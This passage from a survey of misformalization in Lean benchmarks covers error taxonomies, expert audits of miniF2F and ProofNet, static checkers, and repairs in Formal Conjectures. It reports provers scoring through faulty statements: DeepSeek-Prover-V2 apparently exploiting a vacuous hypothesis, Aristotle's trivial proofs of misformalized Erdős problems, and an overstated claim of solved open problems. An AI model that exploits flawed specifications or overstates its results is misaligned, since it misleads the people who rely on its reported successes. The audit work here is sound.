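Wu and colleagues call the first three error types "natural language misunderstanding" and the last three "informal-formal misalignment". They used GPT-4o to label about 10,000 statements on problems from three benchmarks, one of them a subset of FormalMATH. Two models trained for autoformalization, Kimina-Autoformalizer and the team's own StepFun-Formalizer, wrote the statements. Wu and colleagues report that both groups of error are less common in StepFun-Formalizer's output.

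One group combines missing conditions with misread problems, and the other combines swapped quantifiers with undeclared types, so neither isolates the kinds of error discussed here. Undeclared types often make Lean reject the statement, so this count too includes errors that aren't misformalizations.

The team's main example shows how quickly the two groups mix. Donuts come in dozens, a dozen costs $7.49, and Victoria wants at least 550 donuts. What is the least she can pay? She needs 46 dozen, which cost $344.54. Kimina-Autoformalizer wrote:

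```
theorem a : IsLeast {x | ∃ n : ℕ, x = n * 7.49 ∧
    12 ∣ n ∧ n ≥ 550} 344.54 := by sorry
```

Here n counts single donuts at $7.49 each, so 552 donuts would cost $4,134.48. The statement also does not declare x as a real number, which causes a type error. StepFun-Formalizer wrote `x : ℝ` and replaced the last two conditions with `12 * n ≥ 550`, so that n counts dozens. The faulty statement therefore counts as both a misunderstanding of the problem and a type error, although Lean would have reported only the type error.

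GPT-4o's instructions may have raised the counts because they presuppose errors and suggest what those errors might be. They state that there are "some inconsistencies" between the problem and the Lean version, and only later allow the answer "None". They also let GPT-4o choose its own keywords, but give the experts' six types as examples, with missing conditions listed first.

In *LEAN-GAP*, the judge had to choose from a fixed list, and its instructions did not assume an error. But Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge's scores against experts, and they advise using them only to compare systems. Mathematicians reviewed 430 of the exercises, two per exercise, but they produced corrected statements rather than a count of errors by type.

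The judge detects some real errors. In one human-written statement, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged that the inverse of a product a₁a₂…aₙ had its factors in the wrong order, which matters in any non-commutative group.

The judge received only the exercise and the Lean file, so it had little chance to detect a missing hypothesis that the textbook states once for a whole chapter. The translating model hadn't seen the chapter either. Lee and colleagues encountered this problem when preparing the reviewed exercises, and they wrote the inherited assumptions into each one before formalizing it. The 1,639 missing hypotheses are mostly conditions stated in the exercise itself, and the count largely omits conditions that authors leave to convention.

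### The same error under three schemes

The entries below show how each team's annotators would have classified a swapped quantifier, a missing condition that n is positive, and an integer used in place of a real number, based on the team's definitions of its categories.

| Error | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped quantifier | usually not counted, as Isabelle accepts it | logical structure | wrong quantifier or wrong structure |
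| Missing "n is positive" | not counted | missing condition | missing hypothesis |
| Integer for a real | counted only if the types no longer match | wrong Lean object or type mismatch | wrong object |

Even within one scheme, an annotator can often choose between several labels for the same error. The instructions for *LEAN-GAP* tell the judge to check the quantifiers under the heading "structure", and the list of labels contains both "wrong quantifier" and "wrong structure". The label "conclusion too weak" also fits if swapping quantifiers weakens the conclusion, or if a claim that begins "for all real x" is formalized with x as an integer.

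A missing "positive" is more ambiguous than it appears in the table. Suppose the source begins "let n be a positive integer" and the Lean statement has `(n : ℕ)`. One annotator could record a condition error because the hypothesis `0 < n` is absent. Another could record a domain error because n can be 0. A third could record a type error because the model didn't use `ℕ+`, Mathlib's type of positive natural numbers. All three would be right, and a repair based on any of these descriptions would work.

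An exercise from *LEAN-GAP* is even harder to classify. Part of it is the claim that, for an odd prime p and a positive integer n, (1 + p) raised to the power pⁿ⁻² is not congruent to 1 modulo pⁿ. The first Lean version followed the text closely, but Aristotle, an automated prover, found the counterexample n = 1, p = 3. On paper the exponent would be 1/3, and the claim would make no sense. In Lean, 1 − 2 is 0 for natural numbers, so the exponent is 3⁰ = 1, and 4¹ is congruent to 1 modulo 3.

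Requiring n ≥ 2 fixes the statement. The judge's label for a missing hypothesis doesn't apply, although the error looks like one, because the label covers only conditions in the original and the textbook omits this one too. One could also call the error a wrong domain, since n starts at 1 instead of 2, or a type error, since the subtraction truncates. Lee and colleagues blame the textbook's wording and count the Lean version as a correct translation of a faulty exercise.

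With choices like these, a ranking can change without a single statement changing. Among GPT-5's errors, "missing hypothesis" comes fifth with 174. The judge had three more labels for assumptions: a wrong hypothesis (90), an extra one (52) and a missing type class (31), which is how Lean expresses an assumption such as "G is a group". Added together, errors in the assumptions come to 347 and overtake "wrong structure" at 331. But if one also combines the three labels for a wrong, weak or strong conclusion, they come to 431, and conclusions take the lead. (These are sums of labels, and a file can carry several.)

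A single judge's overall verdicts and detailed labels can give different counts of what seems to be the same error. Claude Opus 4.7 gave every file both an overall verdict and detailed labels. The verdict was "vacuous" for 2.2% of GPT-5's files, but 7.6% received the label "vacuous statement". Many exercises have several parts, so perhaps only one part was vacuous in the files that received the label but not the verdict.

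### How firm the order is

The finding that missing hypotheses outnumber wrong quantifiers is more robust than most of these rankings. For Codex, whose output Lean mostly accepted, counting all 215 "wrong structure" labels as quantifier errors would bring the quantifier total to 220, still below the 305 missing hypotheses. Quantifier errors could outnumber missing hypotheses only if many more had been given other labels, most plausibly among the 338 weak conclusions.

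The order also doesn't depend much on how accurate the judge was. If it caught nine in ten missing hypotheses but only three in ten wrong quantifiers, the 1,639 and 59 labels would correspond to about 1,820 and 200 errors. Missing hypotheses would still be far more common, but by about 9 to 1 instead of 28 to 1. The count therefore supports a rough order for these systems on these exercises, but not a rate for either error, because nobody has measured how many of each the judge missed.

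The subject of the exercises also matters, because a model can drop a hypothesis from almost any exercise but can swap "for all" and "there exists" only in one that combines them. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the exercises do. The ratio might be quite different for a textbook on analysis, where many definitions contain "for all ε there exists δ". It might also differ for models newer than the study's version of GPT-5, which dates from August 2025.

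*LEAN-GAP* doesn't support even a rough order for number-domain errors. Its 2,736 "wrong object" labels probably include integers used in place of reals, together with wrong groups, rings and matrices. Abstract algebra also offers fewer chances for that number-domain mistake than a set of inequalities would. Other sources don't supply the missing counts, because the 291 repairs in *Formal Conjectures* concern a curated collection rather than raw model output, and the frequencies in *FormalRx* are for errors that its makers planted.

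## Audits of published benchmarks

An audit of a released benchmark can find only the errors that got past the elaborator and whatever review the benchmark's makers carried out. Some of these errors stayed in place for years while other teams ranked provers on the faulty statements. Audits are weaker evidence than counts from fresh model output of how often models make each error, because the makers had already removed the errors they noticed and people wrote some of the statements by hand.

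### The expert review of miniF2F

For *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared the English and Lean versions of all 488 miniF2F problems. They restored the original competition wording where the English differed from it. They also changed more than 300 Lean statements and wrote a Lean proof for every problem in the new edition, miniF2F-v2, to make sure none was impossible to prove.

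The new edition has two versions. v2s (s for "simplified") keeps the problems close to the old ones, but the English and Lean statements now match. v2c (c for "competition") gives the solver the original task, which may include finding the answer or choosing it from five options.

The reviewers report errors in about 40% of the old Lean statements. They give the sizes of three groups:

| Fault in the Lean statement | Test set (244) | Validation set (244) |
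|---|---|---|
| Impossible to prove | 13 | 3 |
| Simplified | 40 | 48 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 36 |

These add up to 185 statements, or 38%. The fault made the problem easier in 169 of them and impossible in 16. One likely reason for the difference is that people eventually investigate a problem that every prover fails on, but have no reason to recheck one that is too easy once a prover has solved it.

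One of the impossible statements comes from a default value. The problem is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 for a real number r with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3. On paper, r must be positive, because a negative r would make the left side of the hypothesis negative. But Mathlib's power function, with exponent 1/3, sends a negative r to half the cube root of |r|, which is positive. So r = −(3 + √5)³ satisfies the Lean hypothesis, because its "cube root" is (3 + √5)/2 and the reciprocal is (3 − √5)/2, which sum to 3. Since r is negative, r³ + 1/r³ is also negative and can't be 5778. The reviewers confirmed in Lean that negative values break the theorem, and Kimina-Prover proved the corrected version.

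Some of the simplifications are more debatable. A problem from the 1990 American Invitational Mathematics Examination asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0,

which is 13. The old Lean statement assumed that the three denominators are not 0. The reviewers removed these assumptions because the English doesn't state them. The theorem remains true, but a prover now has to rule out three cases in which Lean replaces a fraction with 0, which no contestant had to do.

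Joseph Myers follows the opposite convention when he formalizes Olympiad problems, as he explained in *ProverBench*, a forum discussion started by Rute (2025). If a hypothesis contains a division, he adds the assumption that the divisor is not 0, unless this is obvious. By his rule, the old statement was right and the reviewers' version omits a required assumption. The 40% figure therefore depends partly on which conventions a reviewer expects a statement to spell out.

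### Why the full pipeline scored about 36%

The reviewers also tested models on the whole task, in which a translator turned the English into Lean and a prover tried to prove the translated statement. Lean experts then compared the theorem with the competition problem. The best accuracy was about 36%, according to the abstract. Developers had reported 97% for translation and 69% for proving, which would give a combined rate of about 67% if the two steps were independent.

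Part of the gap comes from the 97% score a model judge gave to a translator called Herald. Lean experts who read Herald's output accepted about 66% of it.

The Kimina autoformalizer and a Kimina prover together solved 60.2% of the test problems when every proof received full credit, but scored 35.2% when proofs of excessively simplified statements received none. The stricter rule also penalizes models for faults in the benchmark's English. For example, problem 5 of the 1997 IMO is to find all pairs of positive integers with a certain property, but miniF2F's English version gives the three pairs and requires only a proof that there are no others, so even a perfect translation of it does not state the original problem.

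On v2s, the same pair of models scored 58.6% under the strict rule. The benchmark therefore caused much of the shortfall, and the 36% isn't a good estimate of how often models can translate and prove a competition problem. With the stronger prover Goedel-V2-7B, the strict score was 49.2% on the old test set and 69.7% on v2s.

Lean experts also sorted Herald's failures on the test problems by type:

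| Fault in Herald's translation | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or incomplete statement | 17.5% |
| Wrong or mismatched type | 16.25% |
| Maximum or minimum wrongly formalized | 16.25% |
| Incomplete assumptions | 12.5% |
| Rejected by Lean | 7.5% |
| Other labels | 30% |

Statements that Lean rejected have their own label, so the type errors here are in statements it accepted. These errors are about as common as missing assumptions, but the percentages are consistent with a total of only 80 failures, of which 13 would be type errors and 10 missing assumptions. The experts listed no type errors for the Kimina autoformalizer. Neither list has a label for quantifier errors.

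### From ProofNet to ProofNet#

Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *ProofNet*, published 371 undergraduate exercises with formal statements in Lean 3. Other developers later converted the statements to Lean 4 with few further changes, so the errors remained. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries (31.8%) and released a corrected set, ProofNet#.

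The auditors checked the benchmark in three rounds. In each round, they read every statement, looked for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, and ran DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. They then read the prover's proofs to see whether any exploited a flaw the auditors had missed. Reading the proofs can expose a weakened statement, which a counterexample search can't.

ProofNet# changes the original ProofNet in several ways. Some changes restore content to weakened statements, and others repair false ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran an automatic search that found five counterexamples in the original and one in ProofNet#. Other changes affect vocabulary. Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet appeared, so ProofNet included its own, while ProofNet# uses the definition Mathlib has since added. The two definitions are equivalent, but a prover can apply Mathlib's theorems directly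 only to the new one.

One of the false statements shows how an indexing error and a default value can combine. The exercise asks for a proof that

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)² ≤ (1·a₁² + … + n·aₙ²)(b₁²/1 + … + bₙ²/n).

ProofNet's Lean version numbers the terms from 0 and uses these numbers as the weights:

```
theorem exercise_6_3 {n : ℕ} (a b : Fin n → ℝ) :
    (∑ i, a i * b i) ^ 2 ≤
      (∑ i : Fin n, i * a i ^ 2) * (∑ i, b i ^ 2 / i)
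```

For n = 1 the only index is 0. The first factor on the right is then 0, and the second contains a division by 0, which Lean also evaluates to 0. The inequality becomes (a₀b₀)² ≤ 0, which is false when a₀ and b₀ are both 1. The weights should be i + 1.

Errors like this affect the scoring of translations as well as provers. Some tests compare a translation with the benchmark's reference formalization, so a correct translation can fail if the reference is wrong. In May 2025, more than two years after ProofNet's release, Rute was still urging people to use ProofNet# instead.

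### A problem that a prover solved through its error

The miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275` says that the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, is 1/5. It asks for the same root raised to the power 6x + 2, which is 121/25. During the discussion that Rute started, Thomas Zhu pointed out that the Lean version was vacuous:

```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
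    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by
  norm_num at h
```

As with `x ^ (1 / 2)`, the exponent evaluates to 0, so the root becomes 1 and the hypothesis reduces to 1 = 1/5. This contradiction proves the statement in one line.

According to Zhu, the Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 teams had both missed the error. Kimina-Prover failed to solve the problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved it by deriving a contradiction from the hypothesis, and Zhu suspected that it had learned during training to exploit faulty statements. One proof is weak evidence for that, since any prover that simplifies the hypotheses would find this contradiction.

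Harmonic had already corrected the problem in its own version of miniF2F, but both teams used other versions. Zhu submitted a fix to the Kimina team's copy, and the team accepted it the same day.

The discussion was mainly about ProverBench, which DeepSeek had just released. Niels Voss tried three neighbouring number theory problems and found errors in all three. One concerns the product of k² + 1 for k from 1 to p − 1, where p is prime. According to the source, dividing the product by p leaves remainder 4 if p leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, and 0 if p leaves remainder 1. The Lean version gives 0 for every prime outside the first case, including 2, and Voss refuted it with p = 2.

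The same line contains a larger error that nobody in the discussion mentioned. The product runs over `range (p - 1)`, which in Lean means the numbers from 0 to p − 2. It therefore includes an extra factor, 0² + 1, which doesn't change the product, and omits (p − 1)² + 1, which leaves remainder 2 on division by p. For p = 7 the result is 2 instead of 4, and the formal statement is false for every prime in the first case. Requiring p to be odd would answer Voss's counterexample but would not fix this error.

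### How a static checker works

Experts can't read thousands of statements every time a benchmark changes, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs, which they call static checkers, to find the most mechanical errors. The checkers search the formal statements for risky patterns without using the English versions.

Take a theorem about integers that contains a/b and has the hypothesis 0 < b. The checker for division works as follows:

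1. Lean elaborates the statement, so that every number has an explicit type and every coercion is visible.
2. The checker goes through the resulting expression and finds the division.
3. It writes down the guard, the condition under which the operation has its ordinary meaning. Here the guard is b ≠ 0.
4. It tries to prove the guard from the theorem's hypotheses. It uses three tactics: `assumption`, which looks for the guard among the hypotheses, `simp`, which simplifies with known facts, and `omega`.
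5. If they all fail, it reports a finding.

In this example `omega` derives b ≠ 0 from 0 < b, so the checker gives no warning. A program that only searched the text for "b ≠ 0" would have given a false one. The other guards are 0 ≤ x for a square root, 0 < x for a logarithm, and b ≤ a for a natural-number subtraction a − b.

Several checkers don't use guards. One searches for small values that satisfy the hypotheses but violate the conclusion. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which would make the theorem vacuous. A third searches the file for axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

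The team ran the checkers on 13 published variants of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Variants | Statements | Findings | Mechanically proven | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 | 56 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 | 11 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 | 5 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 | 79 |

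Division by zero accounts for 1,518 of the findings and subtraction of natural numbers for 796. Another 540 concern functions such as square roots and logarithms outside their usual domain, and 538 concern integer division. (The paper once gives the number of proven findings as 399, but the rows add up to 398.)

### Why the findings are not error rates

The 4,833 findings count many statements more than once, so dividing them by 10,318 does not show that nearly half of the statements are faulty. Two of the miniF2F variants contain the same statements from Harmonic in different arrangements, and each contributes the same 74 findings. A single statement can also produce several findings. In addition, an unproved guard is often harmless, because the checkers' tactics prove only about 60% of the guards that hold.

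In the corrected benchmarks, the number of findings tracks errors only loosely. Poiroux and colleagues repaired 118 ProofNet entries, but the number of findings fell only from 82 to 67. The corrected version of miniF2F, v2s, has more findings (181) than the two Lean 4 versions from the developer Kaiyu Yang (79 and 135). Some of the increase may come from repairs like the one to the 1990 problem, which deleted three assumptions about denominators and left three divisions unguarded.

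The 398 proven findings are firmer, but half of them seem to be the 199 axioms that the checkers found in ProverBench. Some of these axioms are contradictory. One file concerns a function T on pairs of integers with T(1, 0) = 3 and contains these lines:

```
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)

axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3
```

This is a scope error. The problem is about one function T, but the axiom applies to every additive function from pairs of integers to integers, because `T` is a declared variable. In the discussion of ProverBench, Eric Wieser applied the axiom to the function that is always 0. This gives 0 = 3, from which Lean can prove anything.

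Without the axioms, 199 proven findings remain, and 79 of them are counterexamples. The full FormalMATH accounts for 141 of the findings, or about one for every 40 statements. Experts had read all of these statements and a prover had tried to disprove each one, but a search through small numbers still found 55 counterexamples.

Even so, mechanical proof confirms only a small share of the errors. It has confirmed five findings in the original ProofNet, whereas human reviewers found errors in 118 entries.

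Ammanamanchi and colleagues list three counterexamples in v2s, which seems to contradict the claim in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that every statement in miniF2F-v2 has a Lean proof. A statement can't have both a counterexample and a proof, so either the two teams worked on different releases or one of the claims is wrong.

#### Errors without a risky pattern

None of the checkers can recognize a swapped quantifier. The swap adds no division, subtraction or square root, so there is no guard to prove. The closest check looks for unused variables, but both variables usually still appear after a swap. If the swap makes the statement false, the counterexample search may refute it, though the report won't mention quantifiers. The checkers find nothing if the swap makes the statement too easy.

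The same is true of a missing equality case or a missing hypothesis unrelated to arithmetic. The high counts for division and subtraction therefore reflect what the checkers test for and aren't evidence that such errors are more common than quantifier errors. To look for errors of meaning, Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested model judges on 92 problems.

#### Models as a filter for false alarms

Some guards are hard for the tactics to find, such as when a definition elsewhere in the file restricts a variable to positive numbers. The team asked language models to read the surrounding code and decide whether a guard existed. They tested this on 55 warnings from ProverBench that they had labelled by hand; the guard was missing in 42 and present in 13.

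Gemini 3.0 Flash was the most accurate, at 83.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 81.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 81.5% and DeepSeek-V3 at 68.5%. Labeling every warning genuine would be correct in 42 of 55 cases, or 76.4%. GPT-5.2 also dismissed 7 of the 42 genuine warnings, which would be lost if it were used as a filter.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. The results list 17 false alarms that DeepSeek-V3 failed to dismiss, but the set supposedly contains only 13. The team also reports that filtering reduced the warnings for all of ProverBench from 427 to 277 without removing any it had confirmed, but the main audit lists only 107 warnings of these kinds for ProverBench.

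A "genuine" warning means only that the guard is missing. The formula may still be correct, as n(n − 1)/2 is at n = 0.

### What faulty statements do to scores

Unprovable problems lower a benchmark's scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements that their checkers had proved faulty, corrected them by hand and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The gain was small because most of the corrected problems were still too hard for these provers.

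Weakened statements raise scores. In one comparison, provers had lower pass rates on ProofNet#, the repaired version of ProofNet, than on the original. Errors that lower scores can partly offset this effect in a benchmark's overall score.

The miniF2F review allows a closer look at the balance. On the 244 test problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 73.4% on the old statements and 68.1% on v2s. In the table, the last row follows by subtraction from the totals:

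| Test problems | Number | Solved, old version | Solved, v2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in the old version | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified in the old version | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified in the old version | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| All others | 146 | 106 | 105 |
| Total | 244 | 179 | 166 |

The prover gained 5 problems that had been impossible and lost 17 that had been too easy, so the old benchmark's faults had inflated the prover's score about three times as much as they had deflated it.

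This explanation fits Goedel-V2 less well. Its score fell from 82.0% to 74.2%, a loss of 19 problems. It gained 8 of the formerly impossible problems and lost 10 of the simplified ones, so the other 146 problems account for a net loss of 17. The reviewers changed more statements than the three groups contain, which may explain some of these losses. A prover's results also vary from run to run.

All five provers in the review scored 5.3 to 9.8 percentage points lower on v2s than on the old test set, and lower still on v2c, but their ranking was the same on all three. For these provers, the faults in miniF2F distorted the scores more than the ranking.

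## Errors found in open repositories and in claimed results

Open repositories change constantly and leave a public record of each repair, while benchmarks are usually published once and keep their errors until someone audits them. *Formal Conjectures* documents the repairs to Google DeepMind's open collection of research mathematics in Lean, where contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations. The collection contains 7,559 statements: 1,642 open problems, 2,923 solved problems, and 2,994 supporting statements, such as textbook facts and tests of definitions.

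### What the repairs fixed

The maintainers sort the repairs into three levels, according to how far the formalizer was to blame. At the translation level, the text was accurate and explicit, and the formalizer got it wrong. At the underspecified level, the text was accurate but left something out. At the source level, the text itself differed from what its author meant. Within these levels they distinguish six types:

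| Level | Type | What went wrong | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parsed a formula in an unexpected way | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The formalizer missed how Lean treats a type or operator | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | Wrong quantifier, wrong connective or missing hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The text relied on something that specialists take for granted | 23 (8%) |
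| Source | Reporting | The claim changed as authors repeated it, usually through a typo | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The text contained a mathematical error | 1 (0.3%) |

Nearly half of the repairs correct misrepresentations, a category that includes both swapped quantifiers and missing hypotheses. We therefore can't tell from the count whether missing hypotheses outnumber quantifier errors here, as they did in the abstract algebra exercises.

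Semantic type errors can involve more than number types. An early formal version of Erdős Problem 274, about dividing a group into cosets of different sizes, used Mathlib's general notion of a partition. For subgroups, this requires the pieces to generate the group, not to cover it. In the group of remainders modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} would have counted as a partition, although neither contains 1 or 5.

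Erdős Problem 944 shows how much damage a quantifier error can do. The problem asks whether, for all k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph with these properties:

- It needs k colours if neighbouring vertices must differ.
- It needs fewer colours as soon as one deletes any vertex.
- It still needs k colours after one deletes any r edges.

The first Lean version fixed the set of vertices before k and r, so a single set had to work for every k, which is impossible. A finite set with v vertices fails once k is larger than v, because no graph on it needs more than v colours. An infinite set fails because, by a theorem of de Bruijn and Erdős, an infinite graph that needs k colours has a finite part that already needs k. Deleting a vertex outside that part therefore leaves a graph that still needs k colours. The answer to the faulty version is thus provably "no", while the collection lists the repaired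 version as open.

One repair involving natural numbers was to the definition of polynomial growth, which at first required the bound C·nᵈ to hold at n = 0 as well. A simple test is the integers under addition with generators 1 and −1, where the sums of at most n generators are the 2n + 1 numbers from −n to n. This count is at most 3n for n ≥ 1, so C = 3 and d = 1 work there, but at n = 0 the same bound becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false. The maintainers now ask contributors to supply proved tests of this kind with each new definition, and tests and basic facts about definitions make up 36.4% of the collection.

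Natural numbers also caused problems in questions where the solver must fill in the answer. Suppose the question is "what is 1/2 · 2?" and the Lean version sets `1 / 2 * 2` equal to a placeholder. Lean infers the number type only after processing both sides, so a solver could enter either the rational number 1 or the natural number 0 and get a true equation. The collection now declares the answer's type separately, before the solver chooses a value.

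These shares are not error rates for language models. People wrote the early statements entirely by hand, while most recent submissions involve AI tools, including coding agents and autoformalization systems, and the published counts do not separate the two. Human reviewers also read every contribution before it enters the collection, now with help from language models and Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof. The 291 repairs include only errors that someone noticed, whether a person or an AI tool made them.

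### Questions that were wrong at the source

Formalizing a problem sometimes shows that the question itself is incomplete. Erdős Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has whole-number coefficients and does not factor. The original question was whether infinitely many values f(n) are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. After several attempts to formalize the question, three conditions were added: k > 3, k is not a power of 2, and for every prime p there is some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n).

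Two of these conditions are easy to motivate. If k = 3, then k − 2 = 1 and the values could have no prime factors at all. Only 1 and −1 qualify, and f takes those values only finitely often. For the condition on primes, consider

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

This polynomial has degree 5 and does not factor. The product of five consecutive integers is a multiple of 120, so 8 = 2³ divides every value of f, and no value is 3-power-free. A faithful Lean translation of the original question would have had this trivial counterexample.

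*Formal Conjectures* gives Problem 728 as its example of a mathematical error in the source. The problem asks whether, for all positive ε and C, there are a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, both a and b exceed εn, and a + b exceeds n + C log n. As written, the problem has an easy positive answer, because n = 1, a = k and b = k + 1 satisfy every condition when k is large. Divisibility holds because (2k)!/(k!(k + 1)!) is a Catalan number, which is an integer. The last condition only requires 2k + 1 > 1, since log 1 = 0. The repaired version considers only small ε and adds an upper limit of n + C′ log n on a + b, for any C′ > C, which excludes n = 1.

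### Proofs and disproofs that came too easily

Readers rarely notice such shortcuts, but a prover will use any it finds. An unexpectedly easy proof or disproof of an open conjecture is suspicious, so the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect every claimed result on one by hand.

In Problem 918, a disproof revealed a fault in the literature. The problem is to find a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colours, although each part of it with ℵ₁ vertices needs at most ℵ₀. Here ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the three smallest infinite sizes. Erdős and Hajnal included "at most" in 1968, but Erdős omitted it in 1969, and an internal Lean draft required exactly ℵ₀ colours. No graph satisfies that version. If any ℵ₁ of the vertices are coloured with ℵ₀ colours, some colour must cover ℵ₁ of them. Since no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, these vertices form a part of the required size that needs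 only one colour. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, which helped to clear up the discrepancy between the two papers.

Problem 480 had an easy proof instead. It takes an infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 and asks whether infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy

|x(m + n) − x(m)| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the formal statement required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. That leaves n = 0 available. The left side is then 0, and so is the right side, because Lean evaluates division by 0 as 0:

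```
example (x : ℕ → ℝ) (m : ℕ) :
    |x (m + 0) - x m| ≤ 1 / (Real.sqrt 5 * 0) := by
  simp
```

Every m gives such a pair, so any sequence has infinitely many of them. Harmonic's prover Aristotle found a trivial proof through this error. Harmonic claimed on its news page that Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems". The mathematician John Baez, correcting his earlier post, counted three problems behind that claim and noted that the proof of Problem 480 exploited a formalization error.

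Problem 56 concerns sets of whole numbers from 1 to N in which no k + 1 members are relatively prime to one another. The question is whether the multiples of the first k primes form the largest such set. The formal statement omitted a hypothesis, presumably that N is at least the kth prime. Without it, N = 2 and k = 2 give a counterexample. The set {1, 2} is too small to contain three members that are relatively prime to one another, and it is larger than {2}, the set of multiples of 2 or 3 up to 2. The intended conjecture is also false, but the counterexample that Ahlswede and Khachatrian published has k = 212 and is much harder to find. A prover could therefore correctly answer that the conjecture is false by using the trivial case, without having disproved the intended statement.

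Faulty formal statements can also affect benchmarks of open problems. Epoch AI asks systems to prove or disprove 68 Erdős problems in Lean, so a proof or disproof of a faulty statement could be mistaken for a research result.

### Erdős Problem 124

On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn told the Lean forum that Aristotle had proved an Erdős problem "all by itself" and asked whether this was a big deal (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025). Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement, because there seemed to be an issue with Google DeepMind's version. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the Erdős problems website, explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one.

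Both versions start with a set of distinct whole numbers d, called bases, each at least 3, for which the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1) is at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the easier version, the question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers 1, d, d², … of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once. The harder version leaves out the smallest power or powers of each base, always including 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed the harder version in 1996. Erdős posed the easier one alone, in two problem collections of 1997.

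A short argument settles the easier version. List all the powers in increasing order and let x be the next one.

1. For a base d, the powers below x add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), where D is the first power of d that is at least x. That is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
2. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1.
3. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the smaller powers. If those powers already produce every number from 0 to their sum S, then including x produces every number from 0 to S + x.

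For 3, 4 and 7, the list of powers begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9. Sums of the 1s give every number up to 3, adding the power 3 extends this to 6, and adding the power 4 extends it to 10. Continuing this way gives every positive integer, not just the large ones. Without the 1s the argument fails, since 3, 4 and 7 cannot make 5.

Later accounts describe the fault differently. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the prover, Aristotle, exploited "a weaker formulation than Erdős intended", and that nobody had noticed the misformalization before. They cite a December 2025 blog post by Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem. *Formal Conjectures* reports instead that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis that the proof did not use.

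Both can be right, because they compare different things. The Lean statement differed from the easier question by an extra hypothesis, but the proof never used it, so the same proof works without it. The charge that the formulation was too weak concerns the difference between the easier question and the harder one. Whether this difference makes the Lean version a misformalization depends on what Erdős meant in 1997. Bloom raised the possibility that Erdős had the harder version in mind and miswrote it, but called this pure speculation. He described the result as a correct formalization of a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source. If Erdős did miswrite the problem, the error is in his text, which the Lean statement translates correctly apart from the unused hypothesis.

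Google DeepMind's documentation page *Erdős Problem 124* now has a separate theorem for each version of the problem. It credits Alexeev with solving the easier version using Aristotle.

### Errors that provers leave in place

The method works less well for problems that mathematicians have already solved. A disproof is still a warning, but a proof of a weakened statement looks like an ordinary success because people expect a proof to exist.

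It also misses errors that leave a problem about as hard as before. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* audited 100 statements, a random sample from everything in an earlier release except the open problems. They found 14 that were unfaithful:

| Effect of the error | Statements |
|---|---|
| Slightly different meaning, but a valid problem at least as hard | 7 |
| Unprovable as stated | 4 |
| Weaker than intended | 3 |

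A proof attempt is unlikely to expose the seven in the first row, because the altered problem behaves like a normal one. The maintainers ran AlphaProof on each of the 100 statements, ten times with a small search budget and ten times with a larger one, and it produced no disproofs, even for the four unprovable statements. These runs used a version without AlphaProof's additional training on each problem, so the full system might have done better.

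The maintainers call 14% a lower bound. By comparison, 291 repairs amount to about 4% of the 7,559 statements. The two figures cover different sets of statements, but they suggest that many errors have not yet been found.

### The Navier–Stokes formalization

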